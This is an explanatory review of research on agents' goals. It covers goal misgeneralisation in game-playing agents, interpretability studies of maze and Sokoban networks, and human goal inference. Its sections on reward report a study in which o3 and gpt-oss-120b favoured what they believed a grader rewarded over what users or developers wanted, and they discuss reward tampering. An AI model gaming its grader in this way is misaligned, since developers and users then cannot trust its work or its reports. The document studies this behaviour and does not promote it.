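### Predicting an agent in a new environment

On Dennett's view, knowing an agent's goals and beliefs should help to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that such predictions are limited even when the observer knows the agent's goal. The proof assumes that the agent has a model of how the world works, that it chooses whatever the model predicts will turn out best, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

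Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and wants patients to recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit the original data equally well:

| | Original patients: A works | Original patients: B works | New patients: A works | New patients: B works |
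|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model 1 | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| World model 2 | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model chooses B for the original patients, so we can't tell from its earlier behaviour which model it has. For the new patients, an AI with the first model chooses B and an AI with the second chooses A. Dennett's advice to attribute the beliefs that an agent ought to have does not help, because both models are consistent with everything the AI has experienced.

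The uncertainty comes from the 60% of original patients whose blood pressure was at the other level, because nobody has observed how they would respond if it changed. Of all the original patients, 20% had the new level and recovered with A, and 40% had it and would recover with B. If the remaining 60% could respond in any way, A might work for between 20% and 80% of the new patients and B for between 40% and 100%. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

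Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change fixes some variable in this way. In the simplest case, the decision's best possible result must be worse than another decision's worst possible result. Suppose instead that 80% of the original patients already had the new blood pressure, and that 70% of all the original patients both had it and recovered with B, while 10% had it and recovered with A. B would then work for at least 70% of the new patients and A for at most 30%, so the AI would not choose A.

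Observing an agent that has learned in several environments can narrow the ranges further. But the observer can't rule anything out if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, or if it has a hidden goal with no known relation to the one the observer measures. If the two goals are closely related, some limits on the agent's behaviour remain, but they are looser.

These results concern what an observer can know for certain. An observer who has good reason to think one world model is more likely than another could still make useful predictions. Examining the AI's internal workings might provide such a reason.

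### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their arguments concern cases in which the measures seem to give the wrong result. In a maze with no cheese, for example, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, including wandering at random. They raise the same problem for a stone, which cannot move, and for a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes.

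MacDermott and colleagues' definition deals with these cases fairly well. If no action affects the utility, every policy scores zero, and they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure might also help. But in all these cases the best result equals the random one, so the measure divides zero by zero and gives no score.

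A mouse that searches every corner of a maze with no cheese seems to want cheese more than one that falls asleep, yet both score zero. This is because the measure uses the real consequences of each action and leaves out the mouse's mistaken belief that there may be cheese. Testing the mouse in a maze with cheese would help. So would adding its beliefs to the calculation, but the observer would then have to infer those beliefs as well as the goal.

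The *granularity* problem, described in the first section, is more serious. However many tests an experimenter runs, they can always add another condition to the description of a mouse's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide between the resulting goals. In the grid with the cliff, for example, a narrower goal predicted the agent's behavior better than the one the researchers had given it. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their scores depend heavily on which variables the observer considers.

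Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that can see each other and head for the same cheese. If they compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a sign of a poor sense of smell. The computation needed to solve such a game can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

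An observer can still score a mouse without solving the game, by treating the second mouse's actual behaviour as part of the first mouse's environment and calculating the score as before. But the score holds only while the second mouse behaves in the same way. If the second mouse learns to see through bluffs, the first mouse's score may change even though its own policy has not.

Rajcic and Søgaard infer from these problems that a measurement describes how well a system fits a chosen model, not a property of the system itself. This is true of the measures discussed here, but the results are not arbitrary, because once an observer has chosen the variables and the candidate goals, how well each goal predicts the behaviour is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject the measures altogether. They mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures where those assumptions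 are reasonable.

Two goals may predict an agent's behavior equally well in every situation that anyone cares about. Bennett says of beliefs that if no evidence could decide between two of them, neither is the correct one. On a representational account, the agent's internal states might settle which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this, because different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and because part of a goal may lie outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Under teleosemantics, the mouse's goal might be cheese, since the function of its learning was to find cheese, while under an account based only on its present brain state, its goal would be something yellow.

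Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations of many agents, where researchers can observe features such as persistence without first deciding what an agent's goal is. Such simulations could reveal dangerous behaviour that a test of a single agent would miss. But to call an agent persistent, a researcher still has to say what it keeps trying to do, so this approach also faces the granularity problem.

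## What goals have been found inside trained neural networks?

Researchers often cannot identify an agent's goal from its behaviour or its training reward, since agents with different goals can earn the same reward. Some have therefore looked for goals in the internal activity of neural networks.

### When the skills carry over but the goal does not

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate *goal misgeneralisation* experimentally. This is when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. In each experiment, they trained an agent on thousands of varied levels of a simple video game and then changed one feature of the game.

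| Game | Training | Test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Went to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with a line | One yellow line to reach | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

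In CoinRun, the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. In the test, it still crossed the levels competently but generally ran past the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 56%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

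The reward function was correct, but in training the coin was always at the end of the level. This problem differs from a loophole in the reward function, which an agent exploits to earn a high reward in an unintended way. These agents earned a low reward in the test.

More varied training can teach an agent to seek an object rather than the place where it usually appears. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, because when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner, it kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

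In the maze with a line, position gave no clue, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Nothing in the reward function favoured colour, so the preference must have come from the network or the way it learns.

The agent in the game of keys and chests earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so they were worth seeking, and collecting them apparently became a goal in its own right. In the test, half of the keys were useless, but the agent collected them anyway. It sometimes spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

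One agent can also learn two different substitutes for the intended goal. These agents had an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates value and helps train the actor. The CoinRun critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

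### Does reward become the goal?

These agents pursued something that went along with reward in training. A more capable agent might instead come to pursue reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is not the usual result of training. The essay concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network's weights after it acts. In the simplest version, the adjustment is

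change in weights = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where α sets the size of the steps, G is the return that followed action a in state s, and the last term is the direction of change that makes this action more likely in that state. A return of 10 changes the weights ten times as much as a return of 1. But G need not be an input to the network, and the rule works whether or not the network represents reward.

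Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the decisions that led to the reward, which involved recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training has given it no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

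In reply to the objection that training selects agents that obtain a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for spreading genes but produced people who care about food and friendship. The CoinRun agent fits this argument well, since its training selected equally for getting coins and for moving right.

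In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees and expects agents that understand the world well to pursue reward. He argues that training should, over time, favour a policy of choosing whatever will earn reward over a policy of completing the task, because the first earns at least as much reward in training and earns more wherever the two differ. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, answers that an agent may come to want task completion from its first few examples, and may later be capable enough to avoid experiences that would change this. But Byrnes would weaken Turner's claim to say that agents will not *necessarily* pursue reward.

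Lukas Finnveden points out that Byrnes's account is plausible if reward and task performance differ only in extreme cases, such as an agent taking control of its own reward. It is less plausible when people rate the agent's answers, because the agent can then almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the raters will like. Training can favour the pursuit of ratings whenever the highest-rated answer isn't the one that does the task best.

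Whether an agent pursues reward also depends on its learning method. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction uses reward as its target. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern thinks a broad range of algorithms do this. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes it during training. Reward is always a measure of success in this sense, and the dispute is over when the agent also tries to bring it about.

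### Reward inside language models

Turner wrote that the essay did not cover language models, which learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. Such a model may already have learned about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning could from the start strengthen a tendency to please the grader.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for expected reward in the models' internal activity using a *probe*, a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's activity. As the language model writes an answer, the probe predicts the final reward, which is either 0 or 1. Training moves each prediction closer to the discounted prediction at the next step or, at the end, to the actual reward. A probe trained only to predict the final reward could rely on fixed features of the question, such as its difficulty. The paper traces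 the information about expected reward to a small set of "value neurons". Like the value estimates discussed in the previous section, this information is closer to a belief than a goal, so finding it does not show whether the model pursues reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers trained models on invented documents that led them to believe the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another, then measured how often the models did each. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, often did what they believed the grader rewarded on coding and alignment tasks, and later versions did so more often. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour towards what it believed the grader rewarded by 33% on average, and by 86% after the researchers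 had trained it to exploit flaws in its rewards.

This is good evidence for Christiano's side, at least for language models. The intended task and the grader's approval normally require the same behaviour, and the experiment separates them by changing only what the model believes. The experiment does not show that reward is the models' main goal. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it *reliably* chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward, and o3 chose the grader's approval over the intended task often but not always. Seeking a grader's approval is also different from seeking to raise the number the grader produces, which an agent could do by tampering with the software.

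### Cheese in a maze-solving network

The experiments with graders infer a goal from behaviour. Researchers can also look inside a network to investigate whether it encodes its goal's location or a plan for getting there, and whether either encoding affects its behaviour. A probe, like a brain scan, can only show that the information is present. To show an effect, researchers have to change the network's activity and see whether its behaviour changes. In *activation patching*, they replace part of the activity with activity from another run.

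Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. In training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

The network's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two separated, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. Even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, the network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer to the fork in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which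 one it pursues.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It contains 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese, looked at how these maps changed, and found 11 channels that tracked its location.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying information about the cheese's location, though they seem to carry some other information as well.

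The researchers could also redirect the network by manually raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, within a single channel. The network then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. This did not work everywhere, and it worked less well far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

The researchers measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 over all targets when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. For a path of ten moves, a probability of 0.647 per move gives only a 1.3% chance of going straight to the target (0.647¹⁰), and 0.695 gives 2.6%. The network could still arrive after a wrong turn, but the edits control it only loosely. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so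 other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

Another method was to record the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtract the difference while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. Adding a similar edit for the top-right corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the network away. Applying the two successful edits together produced both effects, which suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner at least partly separately.

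### Plans in a Sokoban network

A network that encodes the location of the cheese might still choose each move without looking further ahead. Sokoban is a better game for finding plans because the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well although nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

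They trained probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The simplest probes used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the square's contents on the board, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to predict the agent's future moves.

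The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan became more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the time the probes began to work well.

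Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as never used and to point towards the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's route succeeded in 90% to 99% of levels, and edits to a box's route in 56% to 81%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 4% to 34%. In their examples, the plan that the probes decoded a few moves later also followed the long route, so the edit had changed the plan and not just the next move.

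*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test on standard levels. The table compares how well their probes read each kind of information with how often editing it changed the network's action as intended. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if it works for at least one of the alternative choices.

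| What the probe reads | F1 score | Average effect of editing | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

This is why editing a network's representations gives stronger evidence than reading them with a probe. The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but changing the representation it detected rarely changed the network's behaviour. With probes alone, the researchers might have concluded that the network chooses a box and a target and then works out the moves. The edits suggest that it mainly relies on a map of where each box will go.

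A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the network's activity. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found individual channels that represent movement in each direction and edited those directly. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels had a best-case success rate of 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for editing with the probe. They note that these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, but their results include moves when it was.

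The 2025 study also describes how the network builds a plan. When it detects a box or a target, it activates nearby squares in the channels for movement, forming short paths that its weights then extend one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which can spread back along a path and erase it, leaving room for another route. The researchers identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding the plan. Clearing the memory of these channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

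Eight of those 37 channels mostly mark the locations of targets. The researchers cleared only what the channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network could immediately find the targets again on the board, so the small drop does not show that the network can do without this information. The weights are better evidence that target locations matter, because they start paths at the targets.

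It is unclear whether the network compares plans by how good they are. The 2024 study looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. Bush and colleagues take the network's changes of plan as a sign that it evaluates plans, but the spread of negative activity could explain some of these changes even if the network never gives a plan an overall score. In the 2024 study, when the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped, the network usually made a better plan and followed it, so the edit had changed its route without changing its goal.

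### A language model on a grid

The maze and Sokoban networks each learned a single game and have channels laid out like the board. A language model receives the board as text and has no such layout. In the grid-world study described in the previous section, Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activity just before it began to reason, to predict whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

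The probes labelled the true goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid. But they often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too, which partly explains the high accuracy. The single most likely goal square was on average less than two squares from the true goal, even on the largest grids. The decoded map's overall accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

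Arghal and colleagues checked the model's moves against the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were the best available on that map, compared with about 87% on the true grid. The decoded map is more useful for explaining mistakes, since 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the map. Some of these mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the 57.9% is hard to judge without a baseline, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good.

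The useless keys described in the previous section also affected the model's route. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect it learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. They did not probe for the key, so it is unknown whether the model encoded the key the same way as the goal.

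They also found some evidence of a plan. A decoder that predicted the next ten moves at once got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time. That beats the 0.1% expected from guessing, but so could a decoder that knew only the first move and repeated it. The Sokoban probe, by contrast, predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

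Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's internal activity caused its choice of move by copying that activity between pairs of small grids. The grids in each pair differed only in where the agent or the goal was, and they called for different moves. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once did. Copying also never changed the choice in 144 control attempts where both grids called for the same move, so the procedure had not simply disrupted the model.

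The researchers suggest that the relevant information is spread across many layers, but they tried only three of the layers individually, so another might have worked. Replacing everything the model has computed about one grid with what it computed about another is almost the same as showing it the other grid. The success with all layers therefore confirms that the model uses what it reads, but not that it uses the map that the probes decoded.

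### Is an encoded location a goal?

The studies support different conclusions about what the networks encode and use:

| Study | Location of the goal | Plan | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | Encoded in at least 11 channels | Not the focus | Editing the location partly redirects the network |
| Bush and colleagues | Not the focus | Encoded | Editing the plan changes the route |
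| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Weak evidence for the next target | Encoded far ahead | Strong for box movements, slight for the next target |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Encoded for all targets | Encoded, with a partial account of how it forms | Strong for the plan |
| Arghal and colleagues | Encoded approximately | Encoded for the first few moves | Only when all layers change together |

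Encoding a location is not enough to make it a goal. GPT-OSS-20B also encodes its own location and, less precisely, the locations of the walls, but it is not trying to reach the walls. Its prompt marks the goal with a letter, so a model that reads the prompt carefully would encode the marked location whatever its own goal was. Similarly, when Mini and colleagues copied activity into the maze network from a maze where the cheese was far from the top-right corner, the network ignored that location, just as it often ignored real cheese there.

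An encoded location is a better candidate for a goal if changing it redirects behaviour, as it did for the maze network. But the edit may have made the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else, rather than giving it a new goal. Mini and colleagues' other results favour this explanation, because subtracting the activity linked to cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

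To distinguish a network's goal from its map, researchers would need to change the goal without changing the map. They could train a network to find either cheese or water, depending on a signal at the start, and then look for the activity that records which one it is seeking. If editing that activity sent the network to the water, even from new starting points and around new obstacles, while its channels still encoded the cheese's correct location, the edit would have changed its goal. A network trained only to find cheese may have no such activity. Its tendency to approach cheese could lie entirely in the weights that connect the cheese's location to its moves. In that case, the network would represent where the cheese is without representing the cheese as its goal.

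## How do people infer, adopt and share goals?

People can often work out what someone wants from a few movements, and sometimes they come to want it too. They usually have only the other person's behaviour as evidence, whereas researchers can edit a network's internal activity to find out what goal it is pursuing.

### How infants interpret a reach

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published an experiment on whether infants see actions as directed at goals. A baby watches someone repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then swap places. In one test the person reaches right for the bear, so the path is new but the object is the same. In the other the person reaches left, as before, but gets the ball.

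Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. Woo (2023) recounts in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that 6- and 9-month-olds looked longer when a person reached to the same place as before for a different toy than when the person reached to a new place for the same toy. If they had remembered only the movement, the reach to the new place should have surprised them more. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy.

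The infants seem to have linked the person to the bear, but *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* suggests an explanation that could be simpler than a goal. Infants in its first experiment looked mostly at the object the agent approached and neglected the other one. In Woodward's set-up, a baby who looked mostly at the bear will find the ball relatively new, and may look longer at a hand on the ball for that reason alone. The test with the inanimate object does not fully rule this out, because a hand may draw more attention to a toy than an unfamiliar object does.

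In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) asked more generally whether novelty explains such results. They combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones (0.29 standard deviations). They also looked about 1.7 seconds longer at events that were expected but looked new than at the last familiar event (0.24 standard deviations). The two effects seem to have different sources, since the response to unexpected events was smaller in older infants, while the response to visual novelty was larger in infants who had become more bored beforehand.

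So infants' surprise is probably not just a reaction to visual change. But the analysis pooled studies of reaching with studies of other actions and of physical events, such as balls hovering in mid-air, so it cannot rule out this simpler explanation for Woodward's experiment in particular. One of two tests for publication bias also suggested that studies finding weak effects of surprise were missing.

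Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe better evidence from a task that György Gergely and Gergely Csibra devised. Infants of 6 to 12 months watched an agent go around or over an obstacle to reach a target. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the agent either went straight to the target or repeated its detour. Infants looked longer at the detour, even though it was familiar and the straight path was new. They apparently expected the agent to reach its target efficiently, which goes beyond associating the agent with an object.

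The efficiency of an agent's actions also seems to affect how long infants expect its goal to last. According to *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, 9-month-olds expect an agent to keep pursuing the same object when new objects appear, provided that its earlier action was an efficient way to reach it. Consistency matters too. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes a study in which 14-month-olds attributed a goal to someone who later switched objects, but only if the person's first three actions had all been on the same object.

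Infants are much less successful when they have to predict where a hand will go. In 2012 Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds could do this. When two objects had swapped places and a hand started to reach but stopped, the infants looked ahead to the object it had reached for before, in its new position. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to repeat the finding in two laboratories. The first tested 144 twelve-month-olds in five experiments, which started with an animated fish and moved step by step towards the original videos of a hand. The second tested 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults, 104 people in all. Infants did not look ahead to the goal in any of these experiments, but looked where the earlier movement had led.

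The researchers filmed new videos because the originals were not available, and small differences between the two sets might matter. Infants may also remember the goal but be too slow to use it. In an earlier study that Ganglmayer and colleagues cite, 15-month-olds took longer to look ahead when they anticipated the goal than when they anticipated the path. Slowness would reconcile the failed replication with Woodward's result, since an infant who looks longer at a finished action has had time to think about it. But goals would then give infants little help in anticipating what people are about to do.

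### Planning in reverse

Adults can simply report what they think someone is trying to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that an observer knows roughly how a rational agent would act on each possible goal, and uses this knowledge in reverse. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

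The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer divides the results by their sum to make them add up to 1. The last term, the *prior*, is how likely the goal seemed before the agent acted.

Suppose someone is in a corridor with a café at the right-hand end and a bank at the left-hand end, and both destinations seem equally likely. A person going to the café steps right with probability 0.8, while a person going to the bank does so with probability 0.2. After one step to the right, the probability of the café is

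0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

This becomes the prior for the next step. After a second step to the right, the probability is

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

An observer who started out thinking the bank four times as likely as the café would consider them equally likely after the first step.

The numbers 0.8 and 0.2 come from a model of planning. In the simplest case, every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, and the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), the rule also used in the measure of goal-directedness. For someone going to the café, a step to the right leaves two fewer steps than a step to the left. If β is ln 2, the odds of stepping right are therefore e^(2 ln 2), or 4 to 1.

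An observer also needs some idea of how goals behave over time. Suppose the person takes three steps to the right and then one to the left. The observer's conclusion depends on what they assume:

| Assumption | Probability of the café |
|---|---|
| The person has one goal throughout | 0.94 |
| After each step, there is a one-in-four chance that the person picks a destination afresh | 0.56 |
| Only the latest step matters | 0.20 |

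Baker and colleagues compared models based on each of these three assumptions and a fourth model that allowed for a subgoal on the way, such as posting a letter. In their first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a room with a wall and three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The model in which goals can change matched their average ratings best.

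It also predicted how people responded to changes in the room. People were unsure at first and became more confident once the path pointed to only one goal. In some rooms the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to one of the goals. If the dot went around the wall anyway, people quickly judged that goal less likely, because they were comparing the dot's path with the others it could have taken. They did not make this judgment when the wall was solid and every route led around it.

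The instructions told participants that each dot was an alien moving towards a goal, but did not suggest that its goal might change. The model that allows for such changes also gives less weight to older steps, so it would fit equally well if people forgot them. But forgetting is unlikely here because the dot left a visible trail. Perhaps people are so used to others changing their plans that they allow for it even when nobody mentions it.

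Like the study of invented games, the experiment made the problem easier than usual by listing the possible goals in advance. The model also assumed that the dot could see the whole room. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) drop this assumption and use a model that jointly infers what an agent wants, believes and can see. If someone walks to a closed café and turns back, such a model can infer that they wanted coffee and did not know the café was closed.

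People can also avoid much of this inference by talking. In *What Should I Do Now?* (Colas, Chu and colleagues, 2024), Robert Hawkins describes a study of how people answer yes/no questions, often adding information that suits the questioner's apparent goal. For example, a shopkeeper asked "Do you sell stamps?" might reply "No, but the post office is next door." GPT-3, an early large language model, often left out the additional information that people preferred to give.

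### What a goal is worth to someone

In the corridor, costs help an observer to predict which way a person will walk. The *naive utility calculus*, an account that Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues developed, uses costs to infer how much a person wants something as well. It holds that people expect one another to choose whatever has the highest utility, where

utility = reward − cost

Suppose an apple is within reach and takes 1 unit of effort to get, while a mango is at the top of a tree and takes 6. Someone who climbs the tree must value the mango at least 5 units more than the apple. Taking the apple reveals much less, because the person may like apples better or may prefer mangoes by less than 5 units. An observer who ignored effort would wrongly treat the two choices as equally informative.

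The same action can therefore be evidence of several things. Someone who leaves the mango on the tree, for example, may be a poor climber. Liu and Spelke (2016) note that seeing someone walk into a building lets us draw conclusions about the person's desires, beliefs and competence.

The calculus also defines helping as acting to raise someone else's utility. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* tested whether 12-month-olds understand helping this way and found no support for it. To check that the animations were suitable, the researchers showed 24 other infants one character removing an obstacle from another's path. The second character then either went straight to its object or took a needless detour. Infants looked longer at the detour, and the data were over 300 times as likely if they expected efficiency as if they did not. So the infants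 could attribute a goal to the character who received help, but they showed no sign of understanding that the help made that goal easier to reach.

Other evidence that infants understand helping has weakened too. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), many laboratories repeated a well-known experiment in which one character helps another up a hill and a third pushes it down. Only 49.34% of infants preferred the helper, about what random choice would produce.

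### Taking over someone else's goal

People can learn which goals are worth having by watching others. Molinaro and Collins point out that other people's choices give clues about how desirable, achievable and demanding a goal is, so the observer need not work all this out alone. They call the spread of a goal from one person to an observer *goal contagion*.

In 2004 Henk Aarts, Peter Gollwitzer and Ran Hassin tested whether people automatically adopt goals they infer from other people's behaviour. Participants read a short description of behaviour that implied a goal, such as a student taking a job to earn money. They then had a chance to pursue the same goal in a different way. Participants who were short of money worked faster to reach a task in which they could win some. Participants did not adopt a goal when the person they read about had pursued it in an unacceptable way.

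Later research suggests that the effect is small. In 2021 Hilmar Brohmer and colleagues combined 48 results from about 4,750 participants and found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Correcting for publication bias roughly halved that estimate and left it compatible with no effect. Whether the goal was contagious is also debatable, because people who were short of money presumably wanted it before they read about the student. The text may only have reminded them of that goal.

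An observer who copies another person can copy either the goal or the movements. Suppose an adult carrying shopping pushes a door open with one hip. A child with free hands could *emulate* the adult by opening the door by hand, or *imitate* the adult by using a hip too. Molinaro and Collins conclude from the literature that people tend to emulate when the goal is easy to infer and to imitate when it is not.

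Emulation may begin by 7 months of age. In *Do as I do*, infants of that age watched an experimenter act on one of two toys and then could play with both. They reproduced the experimenter's goal if the action was clearly directed at a goal, even when the experimenter had not completed it, but not if the action was ambiguous. This complements the looking-time studies, where longer looking can have many causes, because these infants had to act on what they had seen.

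Imitation is useful when an action has a purpose that the observer cannot work out. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, describes it as turning the observed movement into a goal in its own right. Uchiyama compares this to hindsight relabelling, in which an agent treats the outcome it reached as if it had been the goal. An apprentice cook who copies every step of a recipe may keep a step that makes the food safe without knowing why it matters, but will also keep any steps that do nothing.

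People also care whose goals they adopt. Molinaro and Collins report that sharing even a "minimal" group with someone, such as wearing the same colour of T-shirt, is often enough for a person to emulate their goals. Cultural similarity, familiarity and power also affect whether goals spread from one person to another, and people are more likely to adopt goals from those whose preferences match their own. What people say to each other influences which goals they see as open to members of their group.

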